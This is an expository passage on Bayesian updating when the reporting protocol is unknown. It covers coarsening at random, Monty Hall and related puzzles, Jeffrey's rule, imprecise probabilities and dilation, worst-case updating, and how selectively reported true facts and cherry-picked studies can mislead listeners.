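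Passing the test doesn't guarantee that CAR is possible. Jaeger gives an example with six possible reports and five worlds. Two of the worlds divide the six reports between them, three each, and the other three worlds also divide them, two each. CAR requires each report to have the same probability in every world where it is possible, and the probabilities of the reports possible in any one world must add up to 1. The six probabilities would therefore have to add up to 2 by the first division and to 3 by the second. Whether CAR is possible depends only on which reports are possible in which worlds, so if it is possible for one prior, it is possible for every prior that leaves the same worlds open.

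In *An algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random*, Gill and Grünwald (2008) describe every protocol that satisfies CAR. They start from a list of sets, possibly with repetitions, in which every world appears exactly k times. The source picks one of the k sets that contain the true world, each with equal probability. If k is 1, the sets are the possible answers to a single question. For the three pairs of doors, k is 2. Every CAR protocol is a random mixture of protocols built this way, but the required k can grow as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. It can be 34 with nine worlds and 10,946 with 21.

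It is hard to imagine a speaker, or any natural process, following such a rule by accident. Jaeger had already proved that, among protocols that use a private source of randomness, only those that coarsen completely at random still satisfy CAR when the odds of that source change. Gill and Grünwald think he was too strict in treating a fair coin as fragile, since coins and dice are common and need no tuning. But they agree that any other kind of CAR protocol will be very rare in practice.

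Statisticians nevertheless use CAR often, because it fits some kinds of missing data. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a drug trial that measures the change in each patient's blood pressure. Researchers learn nothing about the drug's effect on patients who drop out. CAR then means that patients are equally likely to drop out whatever the drug would have done to their blood pressure. If that is true, the patients who stayed are representative of all the patients. But it may well be false. Grünwald and Halpern mention a real trial in which physicians judged that the drug had affected the dropouts very differently than the other patients.

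The incomplete data alone can't show whether CAR holds. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that any pattern of reports is compatible with CAR if nothing else restricts the probabilities of the worlds. Suppose somebody watches hundreds of Monty Hall games, sees only which door the host opens, and finds that he opens doors 2 and 3 equally often. This is consistent with CAR only if the car is always behind door 1 or never behind it. Grünwald and Halpern consider CAR effectively impossible here, because it would require assigning zero probability to places where the car might easily be.

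### Reports that give probabilities

Some evidence doesn't rule anything out and only makes some possibilities more probable than before. Suppose the listener glimpses the die in poor light and comes away 80% confident that the roll is even. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that she keep her old probabilities within the even numbers and within the odd numbers, and change only the totals. A six would then have a probability of 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. In general, if the sets U1 to Un cover every world without overlapping, and the evidence gives them new probabilities a1 to an, then

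new P(V) = a1 × P(V|U1) + … + an × P(V|Un)

Grünwald and Halpern show that Jeffrey's rule agrees with sophisticated conditioning exactly when a version of CAR holds inside each set. The glimpse must be equally probable for a 2, a 4 and a 6, and equally probable for a 1, a 3 and a 5, but it can be more probable for even numbers than for odd ones. If the six pips of a 6 are easier to make out in the dark than the two pips of a 2, the glimpse is also evidence about which even number came up, and Jeffrey's rule leaves that evidence out.

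Jeffrey's rule also requires the evidence to give a probability to every set in such a division. The evidence doesn't do this in the Judy Benjamin problem, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy is a soldier lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She radios her headquarters, which can't say where she is but tells her, before the radio goes dead, that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

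A popular method for such cases is to minimise relative entropy. From all the distributions that satisfy the new constraint, the listener picks the one closest to her old distribution P, where the distance of a candidate P′ from P is the sum over all worlds of

P′(w) × log(P′(w) / P(w))

This gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule when Jeffrey's rule applies. For Judy, it correctly gives the Red quadrants odds of 3 to 1. But it also raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.5 to about 0.53, even though the message was only about what to believe if she is in Red.

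The shift has some justification. If headquarters had said that Judy was certainly not in the Red Second Company area, naive conditioning on that fact would raise the probability of Blue to 2/3, and the method gives a smaller rise for a weaker message. But the method raises Blue for any reported odds other than even. Judy could therefore predict, before she switched on the radio, that Blue would not become less probable and would almost certainly become more probable. Prisoner A made the same mistake when he expected his chances to improve whichever name the warden gave.

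Grove and Halpern (1997), in *Probability Update*, solve the problem by ordinary conditioning in a larger space. Their space includes the probabilities that headquarters might assign to the four quadrants, and Judy initially treats all such assignments as equally likely. They also assume that headquarters could send only messages giving its odds within Red, and that it reports those odds correctly. On these assumptions, Judy learns nothing from the message about how much probability headquarters gives to Red as a whole, so her probability for Blue stays at 0.5.

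| Quadrant | Before the message | Minimum relative entropy | Grove and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.25 | 0.351 | 0.375 |
| Red, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Blue, Headquarters Company | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.25 |
| Blue, Second Company | 0.25 | 0.266 | 0.25 |

Most people find it more sensible to leave the probability of Blue unchanged, but that answer also depends on a protocol. If headquarters were more likely to talk about Red when it believed she was there, the message itself would be evidence for Red. The relative entropy answer has a more serious problem, because the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that no larger space of this sort makes it correct.

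Grünwald and Halpern extend this result to simpler messages, which only give new probabilities to two overlapping sets. If a source might send either of two such messages, minimising relative entropy can't be right for both unless each reduces to a case for Jeffrey's rule, and almost no such messages do. But the method comes very close to sophisticated conditioning when the evidence is the average of a large number of outcomes, as it is in many of the method's successful applications.

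### Shafer's demand for a protocol

Judy could hardly have listed every message headquarters might send, let alone assigned each one a probability. In 1985 the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that conditioning on B is legitimate only if a protocol has already specified B as one of the things the person might learn.

Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, describe one of his examples. A dealer shuffles four cards, the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades, and deals two of them to a colleague. The probability that she has both aces is 1/6. If he asks whether she has an ace and she says yes, the probability rises to 1/5. If he asks whether she has the ace of hearts instead, a yes raises it to 1/3. But suppose he asks whether she has an ace, and she says yes and then volunteers that she has the ace of hearts.

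Let a be the probability that she adds this remark when she has both aces, and b the probability that she adds it when she has the ace of hearts and a deuce. There are two hands of the second kind, so the probability that she has both aces is a/(a + 2b). This is 1/3 if a equals b. It is 1/5 if she always names an ace and picks one at random when she has two, since b is then twice a. It is 1 if she would make the remark only with both aces. Unlike the dealer's question, her remark came with no protocol, so we don't know which of these cases applies.

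Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, starts from the old justification for conditional probability. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre treated the probability of A given B as the fair price of a bet on A once B has happened. This makes sense in a game whose rules determine what a player will learn and when. Shafer thinks Thomas Bayes went further than this argument allows by applying the same formula to cases where A has already been settled and somebody then learns that B happened, but not whether A did. To use the formula there, she has to judge that the way she learned B has no bearing on A, which the mathematics can't establish.

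Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, represents a protocol as a tree that branches each time something new becomes known. Three coin tosses, learned one after another, have eight possible sequences and therefore 256 events, if an event is any set of sequences, but the tree has only seven branching points. Somebody who watches the tosses may learn that the first was heads, but she never learns only that exactly two of the three were heads. Shafer concludes that it is an illusion to think the model provides a way to update on every event.

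The usual Bayesian reply is that she should condition on everything she has learned, including the fact that she learned it. Many Bayesians accept that conditioning on the event alone is seldom enough. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) cites Bruno de Finetti, and Bernardo and Smith, as saying that a person who learns one thing usually learns other relevant things too. If she doesn't know the protocol, she can assign a probability to each possible one. The weighted average of several protocols is itself a protocol, so the theorem about CAR still applies. Grünwald and Halpern add that their framework doesn't depend on any particular view of probability. The probabilities of the host's habits might be frequencies taken from weeks of watching the show, or just the contestant's opinion.

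Shafer answers that this reply concedes his point. It requires a probability model of the person's whole learning process, and once that requirement is explicit, it is obvious that she often can't meet it. He made the same complaint about the three prisoners in his 1992 *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, where he argued that the prisoner can get a sensible answer by assuming that the guard chooses between two names with probability 1/2, but may have no evidence for that number.

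Unexpected evidence is even harder to handle, because the person has to invent the protocol after hearing the report. *A definition of conditional probability distribution with non-stochastic information* (2011) objects to assigning a probability to something that has already been observed, and instead proposes choosing the new distribution by minimising a loss function. Shafer sees conditioning as one tool among several, and thinks people also need ways to weigh and combine evidence they didn't anticipate.

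In the 1992 paper, Shafer was less strict about protocols. He allowed that a Bayesian argument can persuade without one if nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. The guard fails this test because his answer never rules out the prisoner who asked. Shafer wanted to define "no systematic bias" more exactly, but the only way he could see was to describe a random mechanism, such as drawing a question at random and answering it truthfully. He recognised that this would bring back the protocol he had admitted was missing. Grünwald and Halpern later used the same random-question procedure to generate data that satisfy CAR.

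Shafer is right that conditioning always involves an assumption about the source, and that people often make that assumption without evidence. But he asks for more than the calculation requires. A listener who has heard a report needs to know only how probable that report is in each world it leaves open, relative to the others. The dealer needs the ratio of a to b, and can estimate it from what he knows of his colleague without modeling everything else she might have said. Jaeger draws a similar distinction between CAR for the one observation someone has made and CAR for every observation they might have made, and considers the narrower condition more natural for a Bayesian.

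Judging each report only as it arrives is still risky. Prisoner A's answer of 1/2 could be right after the warden names B or after he names C, but no single protocol for the warden makes it right in both cases, for the same reason that no Monty Hall host can satisfy CAR for both of his reports.

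## Updating when the protocol is unknown

A listener who doesn't know how a source chooses its reports can assign probabilities to the protocols it might be following. Alternatively, she can work out an answer for each possible protocol and keep the whole range, or pick the answer whose worst result across those protocols is best. The Monty Hall game is a good test of these responses because a contestant may not know how the host chooses between two goats, or whether he has to offer her a switch.

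### A prior over protocols

Suppose the host is hostile with probability a. A hostile host offers a switch only to a contestant who has picked the car, as Hall did at his dining table. Any other host always shows a goat and offers a switch, and he tosses a coin when he has two goats to show. If the contestant has picked the car, both kinds of host make the offer. If she has picked a goat, she gets an offer only if the host is not hostile, which has probability 1 − a. After an offer, the probability that the car is behind her own door is therefore

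(1/3) / [1/3 + (2/3)(1 − a)] = 1/(3 − 2a)

This is 1/3 when a is 0, 1/2 when a is 1/2, and 1 when a is 1, so switching improves the contestant's chances only if a is below 1/2. Counting wins gives the same threshold. A contestant who always sticks wins a third of her games whatever the host does. One who accepts every offer wins only when she has picked a goat and the host is not hostile, so she wins (2/3)(1 − a) of her games.

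The offer is also evidence about the host. A hostile host makes an offer in a third of his games, and the other kind of host always makes one, so an offer lowers the probability that the host is hostile from a to a/(3 − 2a). If a is 1/2, it falls to 1/4, and the probability that the contestant's own door has the car is 1/4 + (3/4)(1/3) = 1/2. If she didn't update her probability that the host is hostile, she would get 2/3 instead. With that mistake, she would refuse to switch whenever a was above 1/4, even though switching is better whenever a is below 1/2.

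Hall told Tierney in 1991 that a contestant should switch if the host has to open a door and offer a switch. If the host has a choice, Hall said, she should beware, because "It all depends on his mood." In a game they had just played, Tierney picked door 1, Hall opened door 3 to show a goat, and Tierney decided to switch. Hall then offered him cash to stay, starting at $3,000 and rising to $5,000. Tierney refused, switched and got a goat. Hall explained that he had raised the offers to make Tierney think the car was behind door 2. A prior over this host's protocols would have to cover his use of money as well as his choice of doors.

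Even in the simple model, the contestant needs a value for a. A regular viewer might estimate it from how often the host offers a switch, which in this model is 1 − 2a/3 of games. If she saw offers in fewer than two-thirds of games, she would conclude that a was above 1/2 and that contestants should stick. But a host who tossed a coin to decide whether to make an offer would make one in about half his games, and switching would still win two-thirds of the time. The viewer therefore also needs to record how often contestants who got an offer had picked the car.

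A contestant who has never seen the host before can only guess at a. If she thinks a could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability for her own door could be anything from 0.42 to 0.63, and she doesn't know whether to switch. Gardner suggested to Tierney that the host promise in advance to open another door and offer a switch. If she believes the promise, a is 0 and she doesn't need to estimate it.

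A prior for q, the probability that the host opens door 3 when both unchosen doors hide goats, is much easier to choose than a prior for a. In a single game only the prior's mean matters, and if the contestant has no reason to think the host favours either door, that mean is 1/2 by symmetry. Symmetry gives her no value for a, because a hostile host and an ordinary one are not interchangeable.

### Keeping every protocol

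Now suppose that the host has to offer a switch, but the contestant refuses to assign probabilities to the values of q. When he opens door 3, her probability for her own door changes from 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2], because it equals q/(1 + q) and q can be anything from 0 to 1. She can't give a single probability of winning by switching, but she can still decide to switch, because switching is at least as good as sticking for every value of q.

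De Cooman and Zaffalon derive this result in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, using a general method that allows every protocol consistent with the rules. In their terms, the contestant "almost-prefers" to switch. She would switch if paid any amount, however small, but she does not strictly prefer switching because the two doors are equally good if q is 1.

The conclusion changes if the host may also decline to open a door. The probability that the car is behind the contestant's door is 1 if he opens another door only when she has picked the car, and 0 if he does so only when she has picked a goat. The interval becomes [0, 1], and de Cooman and Zaffalon find that neither choice is even almost preferred.

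They apply the same reasoning to a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it perfectly. A patient's result is missing. If a doctor conditions only on the result being either positive or negative, the patient is 99% likely to be healthy. But the laboratory might lose only positive results, or only negative ones, so the probability that the patient is healthy could be anything from 0 to 1. Their method gives no diagnosis until the doctor finds out more about why results go missing. Anything she learns can narrow this range but can't contradict it.

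The interval would still be [0, 1] if the disease affected one person in a million. De Cooman and Zaffalon prove that the prior probabilities have no effect on the result whenever each state of the world that could have led to a report could also have led to a different one. The updated probabilities can then be any distribution over the possibilities that the report doesn't rule out. This is a serious drawback, because somebody who volunteers a fact could nearly always have kept quiet. After almost any remark, a listener who allowed every protocol would have no opinion about the possibilities still open, however improbable some of them were beforehand.

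The method gives more useful answers when only part of the evidence is missing. De Cooman and Zaffalon propose a conservative updating rule for these cases. It fills in the missing values in every possible way, conditions on each completed record, and reports the lowest and highest results. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a patient's symptoms make a disease 90% likely if a scan is positive and 60% likely if it is negative. If the scan result is missing, the range is 60% to 90%, and the disease is the better diagnosis either way. If a negative scan would have made the disease only 20% likely, the rule leaves the diagnosis open. The rule assumes that if the doctor knew the scan result, learning that it had been missing would tell her nothing more about the disease.

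*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) gives a later rule that requires considering every possible value only for data hidden by an unknown process. If a fire destroyed some of a patient's records at random and a clinic withheld others for reasons the doctor didn't know, the doctor would consider every possibility only for the withheld records.

### Dilation and learning

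If the host opens door 2 instead of door 3, the probability for the contestant's own door is (1 − q)/(2 − q), which also runs from 0 to 1/2. She therefore knows before he moves that her exact 1/3 will become the interval [0, 1/2] whichever door he opens. This effect is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman first studied it systematically in 1993. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) repeats Seidenfeld and Wasserman's example of a patient who has a fatal disease with probability 1/2. His doctor plans a blood test that will widen this probability to the interval [0, 1], whatever the result. Seidenfeld and Wasserman asked whether the patient should allow the test, or even pay to avoid it.

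Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Demystifying Dilation* that this conflicts with Good's proof that using evidence that costs nothing never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose the contestant can pay 0.30 for a ticket that is worth 1 if the car is behind door 1 and nothing otherwise. Before the host opens a door, the ticket's expected value is 1/3, so she would buy it. Afterwards its expected value could be as low as 0, so she turns it down if she judges it by the worst case. This happens whichever door he opens, so she would do better not to look.

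But a plan to buy the ticket whichever door he opens is worth 1/3 − 0.30 for every value of q, because the probabilities for her own door after the two possible openings average to 1/3. No single host gives her door the low probability after both openings. She gives up a good bet only because she imagines a different worst host each time, and she can avoid the loss by planning in advance and keeping to the plan.

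Some critics think that dilation refutes the idea of representing belief by ranges. Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation can happen only if the evidence doesn't rule out a dependence between the two events. If the contestant knows that the host tosses a coin, the door he opens is independent of whether she has picked the car, and her probability stays at exactly 1/3. On this view, the interval accurately records that she doesn't know whether his choice is a clue. That seems right for Monty Hall, but it doesn't settle what she should pay for the ticket.

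Obradović and Ziegler show that dilation can also arise in ordinary medical practice. Doctors are supposed to combine a patient's initial probability of illness with a test's sensitivity (the probability of a positive result in someone who is ill) and specificity (the probability of a negative result in someone who is healthy). When these rates are uncertain, doctors are supposed to repeat the calculation for every plausible pair. The test causes dilation if the plausible pairs include one that adds up to 1, which would make the test worthless, and another that doesn't.

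An influential study early in the Covid-19 pandemic recommended chest CT scans for detecting the disease because the scans had found 96.5% of the patients who tested positive by PCR. But PCR results can also be wrong, so the scan's true error rates are uncertain, and Obradović and Ziegler find the study's data consistent with dilation. A doctor who judged treatments by their worst case would have no reason to order a test that causes dilation, even if it were free, and would prefer to avoid it if it cost anything.

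*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) discusses both dilation and belief inertia, in which a range of probabilities fails to shrink as evidence comes in. Suppose a viewer learns after each game where the car was, and records which door the host opened whenever he could choose between two goats. If she starts with every possible prior over q, some of these priors are so concentrated that 20 games barely change them, and others would barely change after 20,000, so her range for q stays at 0 to 1 however many games she watches.

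The listener can learn if she excludes the priors that evidence changes least. A model by the statistician Peter Walley allows only priors that count for as much as a fixed number s of imaginary past observations. If the host opened door 3 in k of the n games in which he had a choice, the probability that he will open it the next time he has a choice lies between k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s). With s equal to 2 and ten openings of door 3 in 20 such games, this range is 0.45 to 0.55. The probability that the car is behind the contestant's own door after the host opens door 3 then lies between 0.31 and 0.35, instead of between 0 and 1/2. So wide intervals don't have to prevent learning, but the listener needs a record of the source's past choices that she can check against the truth, and she has to be less neutral about priors.

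### Guarding against the worst protocol

*Robust Probability Updating* looks for a single answer that is safe under any protocol, by treating the problem as a game between a quizmaster and a contestant. Both know the prior probabilities. The quizmaster sees the true state of the world and makes a true report, using any rule he likes. The contestant hears the report and assigns a probability to each possible state. A loss function scores her answer against the truth. She tries to minimize her average loss, which the quizmaster tries to maximize.

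Two common loss functions are logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true state, and Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors of all her probabilities. Suppose she gives her own door probability p whichever door the host opens. Her Brier loss is 2(1 − p)² if the car is behind her own door and 2p² if it is behind the other one, so her average loss is

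(1/3) × 2(1 − p)² + (2/3) × 2p²

This is smallest when p is 1/3, where it equals 4/9. The formula doesn't contain q, so the host can't increase her loss by changing how he chooses between two goats. No answer can guarantee a loss below 4/9, because against a host who tosses a coin, the correct probability is 1/3 and her lowest possible loss is 4/9. Logarithmic loss also gives 1/3 for her own door and 2/3 for the other.

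A contestant who was sure that the host opens door 3 whenever he can would give her own door a probability of 1/2 if he opened door 3 and 0 if he opened door 2. Her average Brier loss would be 1/3 if she was right about the host, and 5/6 if he instead opened door 2 whenever he could. The cautious answer would raise her loss by 1/9 in the first case and lower it by 7/18 in the second.

*Safe Probability* (2016) proves a related guarantee. If the contestant acts on a probability of 1/3 for her own door, and the loss function treats the doors alike, her decisions turn out on average exactly as well as she expects, whatever q is. The guarantee doesn't cover the case where someone sells her the 0.30 ticket only in games where the host has opened door 3. If q is 0, the car is never behind her own door in those games, so she loses her money every time.

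For logarithmic loss, the hardest protocol for the contestant satisfies a condition that *Robust Probability Updating* calls reverse CAR. Each state must have the same probability after every report that the quizmaster uses and that is consistent with that state. This is CAR with the roles of states and reports exchanged. In Monty Hall, for example, the contestant's own door has probability 1/3 whichever door the host opens.

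The same condition determines the answer in the earlier example, where a speaker says either that a die roll is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. A listener who knows nothing about how the speaker chooses should answer as if the speaker flips a fair coin when both reports are true. This hedges between a speaker who would always choose the first report on a 3 or 4 and one who would always choose the second.

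But the answer can depend on the loss function. Suppose the contestant has picked door 1, and we split door 3 into two smaller doors that each hide the car with probability 1/6. The host opens either door 2 or both small doors. Under logarithmic loss, she should still give door 1 a probability of 1/3 in both cases. Under Brier loss, she should give it about 0.38 if he opens the small doors and 0.28 if he opens door 2. Logarithmic loss depends only on the probability she gave to the true door, while Brier loss also depends on how she spread the rest. If the car is behind door 1, a given amount of probability on the wrong doors adds less to her Brier loss when it is split between two doors than when it is all on one. The host can therefore increase her loss more by leaving only one other door closed, so in the worst-case protocol he opens the small doors more often than door 2 when the car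 is behind door 1.

The worst-case protocol is the same for a wide class of symmetric loss functions if every report leaves at most two states open, or if every report rules out exactly one state. Monty Hall meets both conditions. The result also holds when the reports form a matroid, which means that any state left open by one report but not by another can be swapped for some state left open only by the other to give another possible report. For any other connected set of reports in which none is contained in another, the worst-case protocols for logarithmic and Brier loss differ under some prior. The two reports about the die form such a set, so the two protocols would differ for some loaded die.

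This is awkward for anyone who wants to know what to believe before deciding what to do. *Robust Probability Updating* offers a partial reply for someone who bets repeatedly and can spread all her winnings over the possible states each time. The logarithmic answer gives her money the highest guaranteed growth rate, whatever odds the bets pay.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

If the host may withhold the offer to switch, sticking has the best worst-case result. It wins a third of games under any protocol, while switching never wins against a hostile host. The table compares sticking with the other responses.

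| Response | Host must offer a switch, q unknown | Host may withhold the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over protocols | Own door 1/3 if q averages 1/2, so switch | Own door 1/(3 − 2a), so switch if a is below 1/2 |
| Keep every protocol | Own door 0 to 1/2, switching never worse | Own door 0 to 1, no preference |
| Guard against the worst protocol | Own door 1/3, so switch | Stick |

When the host has to offer a switch, the contestant loses little by guarding against the worst-case protocol. *Robust Probability Updating* points out that a worst-case answer can be read as a recommended prior over protocols, and here it is the prior a Bayesian would probably choose. The paper leaves open how much a worst-case answer loses in general against a non-adversarial source, such as one that picks at random among the true reports.

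It also concedes that such adversaries are rare. A newspaper may choose stories to increase its sales, and a company may present its results in the best light, but neither is trying to make its audience's predictions as bad as possible. Some sources, such as a process that loses test results, are not agents and so have no intent to mislead.

When the host may withhold the offer, following the worst-case rule can lower the contestant's chance of winning. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is hostile. She would win 66% of games by accepting his offers, but under the worst-case rule she sticks and wins 33%, because the rule gives no weight to how improbable a hostile host is. To justify switching, she has to judge that a, the probability that the host is hostile, is below 1/2. She doesn't need an exact value, but she does need some evidence about the kind of host she is facing.

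## True facts picked by an advocate

An advocate chooses which facts to report in order to move a listener towards one conclusion. The listener usually knows which conclusion that is, whereas a contestant facing Monty Hall has to guess what kind of host he is. However, the listener seldom knows how many facts the advocate looked through to find the ones he presents.

Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do bear blue stamps more often than empty ones. However many kinds of sign he can choose from, he can't make a buyer believe whatever he likes if she conditions on his reports. As with prisoner A and the warden, her probabilities after the possible speeches must average out to her starting probability, so if some speeches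 persuade her, others must leave her more doubtful.

### Five favourable items out of twenty

Suppose the evidence about H comes in separate items. Each item favours H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false, independently of the others. The listener thinks H is as likely as not. She then checks five items and finds that all are genuine and favour H.

If these were the first five items anybody examined, each multiplies the odds of H by 1.5. Their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5^5, or about 7.6, which raises the probability of H to 0.88.

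Now suppose that an advocate holds 20 items and, whenever at least five of them favour H, shows five of the favourable ones chosen at random. The listener learns only that at least five of the 20 items favour H. This is almost certain if H is true and has probability 0.949 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, because the advocate could nearly always find five favourable items even if H were false.

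If he instead shows every favourable item he has, the other 15 must be unfavourable. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5^5 divided by 1.5^15, which is 1.5^−10, or about 0.017, so his report is strong evidence against H even though all five facts in it are true and favour H.

| Protocol | Chance of the report if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
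| Reports the first five items examined | 0.078 | 0.010 | 7.6 | 0.88 |
| Shows five favourable items out of 20 whenever he can | 0.9997 | 0.949 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| Shows every favourable item out of 20 | 0.0013 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Davis (2019) argues in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that selective reporting never misleads a listener who knows the source's reporting rule, but can badly mislead one who has the rule wrong. In the table, a listener who mistakes the last source for the first assigns a probability of 0.88 when she should assign 0.017.

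A known advocate can still be persuasive if he sets himself a harder task. Suppose he holds 20 items and shows 12 favourable ones whenever he can. He can do this about 60% of the time if H is true and 6% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of about 10.5. Twelve unselected items that all favoured H would have a ratio of about 130.

How the advocate picks among his favourable items can also matter. If he works through a numbered list and shows the first five that favour H, the listener can tell from their numbers how many he skipped. If the fifth one is item 10, he skipped five unfavourable items, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

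### An unknown stock

Suppose the listener is 90% sure that the advocate holds only five items, and gives a probability of 10% to his holding 20. He shows five favourable items whenever he can. She might be tempted to average the ratios 7.6 and 1.05 with those weights, which gives 6.9. But the correct likelihood ratio is

(0.9 × 0.078 + 0.1 × 0.9997) / (0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 0.949) ≈ 1.6

An advocate with only five items will rarely find that they all favour H, but one with 20 can nearly always find five that do. Seeing five favourable items therefore raises her probability that he had 20 from 10% to 71%. Even if she had been 99% sure that he had only five, the likelihood ratio for H would be 4.4.

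If the advocate shows every favourable item he has, five favourable items from a stock of N have a likelihood ratio of 1.5^(10−N). They therefore support H if he held fewer than ten items in total and count against it if he held more.

An advocate usually presents his items one at a time, and the listener doesn't know when he will stop. Suppose he has 20 items and presents every one that favours H. After the tenth, she knows that at least ten favour H, and her probability for H is 0.78. If he stops there, she learns that exactly ten favour H and ten don't, so her probability falls back to 0.5. If he continues to a twelfth item, her probability rises to 0.91, and if he then stops, it falls only to 0.84.

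Yudkowsky described this pattern in the comments on his essay, replying to a reader who thought the listener should lower her probability as soon as she learns that a clever arguer is about to speak. Another commenter objected with the example of an arguer who dies from a lightning strike just as he begins. The listener's probability should then stay at about 1/2, because she has learned nothing about how much he had to say.

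These calculations assume that the listener knows only what the advocate has shown her. Somebody who has followed a dispute for years may already know most of the unfavourable items. If she knows every item but one, and the advocate shows her that the last one is favourable, it multiplies her odds by the full 1.5. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome fact because somebody selected it. He says that a person annoyed by an opposing argument is probably already familiar with the case, and has no reason to infer that her own side has further facts she hasn't heard.

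### Selection and the likelihood

Statisticians have disagreed about whether Bayesians need to correct for selection. *Bayesian Selective Inference*, a 2020 paper, quotes Philip Dawid's 1994 argument that they don't. Dawid reasoned that a Bayesian's final probabilities already take account of the data, so they should be the same whether she chose her question in advance or because the data suggested it. The paper describes this as the predominant view until recent years.

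Dawid's argument works well for an example by Stephen Senn, which *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) repeats. A laboratory tests many compounds and estimates the true effect of the one with the best result, y. The true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement error has variance 4. The expected true effect of that compound is y/5, however many others were tested. The prior already discounts a large measurement because it treats large effects as rare, and the other compounds' results add no further information about this one.

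Mandel and Rinott, in *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints*, consider pharmaceutical companies that run many experiments and may publish only some of them. Yekutieli explains that they found the effect of this selection depends on whether each experiment has its own unknown success rate or all of them share one. As an invented example, suppose a good drug cures three patients in four, a poor one cures one in four, and half of all drugs are good. A company tests its drugs on two patients at a time and publishes the first trial in which both recover. Both patients recover with probability 9/16 if the drug is good and 1/16 if it is poor.

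If the company tried a different drug in each trial, the drug in the published trial is good with probability 0.9, because the failed trials tested other drugs. But if the company kept testing the same drug until both patients recovered, it would eventually have got that result with either kind of drug, so the probability stays at 0.5. The reader can correct for this by dividing the likelihood of the published result under each hypothesis by the probability, under the same hypothesis, that a trial would pass the filter. Here the result is 1 for both a good drug and a poor one.

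The problem arises because the company had other chances to succeed, and its willingness to hide failures isn't enough to cause it. If the company ran one trial of one drug and would have hidden a failure, a published success still has a likelihood ratio of 9. An advocate for H resembles the company that keeps testing one drug, since everything he discards bears on the same hypothesis as what he shows.

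Statisticians can ignore the process that hides some of their data under a related condition, called "missing at random". As with CAR, the idea is that, given the visible data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) say in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that the literature has used the term inconsistently. An advocate deliberately violates this condition by leaving items out because of what they would show.

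Sources with no case to make can violate it too. The statistician Karl Broman tweeted that the first 11 socks he took from his laundry were all different, and Rasmus Bååth used this to estimate what socks Broman had. *Broman's Socks and the Nature of Scientific Reporting* (2014) objects that the estimate leaves out how the tweet came about. Broman also had to find his socks remarkable, and readers would probably not have seen the tweet if somebody he followed had recently made a similar observation.

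Standard significance tests quickly become unreliable when results are selected. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when there is no real effect. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers a researcher who tries a new algorithm on N datasets and reports only the best result. If the algorithm is no improvement, the probability that he can report a significant improvement anyway is 1 − 0.95^N, or 64% for 20 datasets. The paper proves that he can also make a false claim of improvement when he has to report results on half of the datasets.

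Readers can sometimes detect such selection. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, reviews methods that use the distribution of p-values or systematic replications. But *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) gives an example that readers could not detect from the reported results. True effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so half are negative, and each study measures its effect with an error that has the same variance as the true effects. A journal calculates the probability that the effect behind each result is positive, and publishes the result with that probability. By Bayes' rule, the published results have the same distribution as they would if every true effect were positive and the journal published everything, even though a third of them come from negative effects.

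### A propagandist who shares only real studies

In 1954 a research committee set up by American tobacco companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether this tactic can work when every study the propagandist shares is genuine.

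The scientists in the model choose between treatments A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but they know only that its rate is either that or 0.5 − ε. In each round, the scientists who think B is probably better try it n times. All the scientists then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Policy makers run no trials. They start with a probability below 1/2 that B is better and update on what some of the scientists report. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that suggest A is better.

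Weatherall and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times at each setting and looked at the runs in which all the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth. Without a propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists'. With one, policy makers in many settings became almost certain that A was better, although nobody had falsified or suppressed a study.

The propagandist needs misleading results, so he does best when the difference between treatments is small and trials are small. If B succeeds 55% of the time, it will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26% of ten-patient trials, 13% of 100-patient trials, and under 0.1% of 1,000-patient trials. Having more scientists doesn't necessarily help policy makers, because if each still listens to the same number of scientists, the extra ones mainly give the propagandist more results to choose from.

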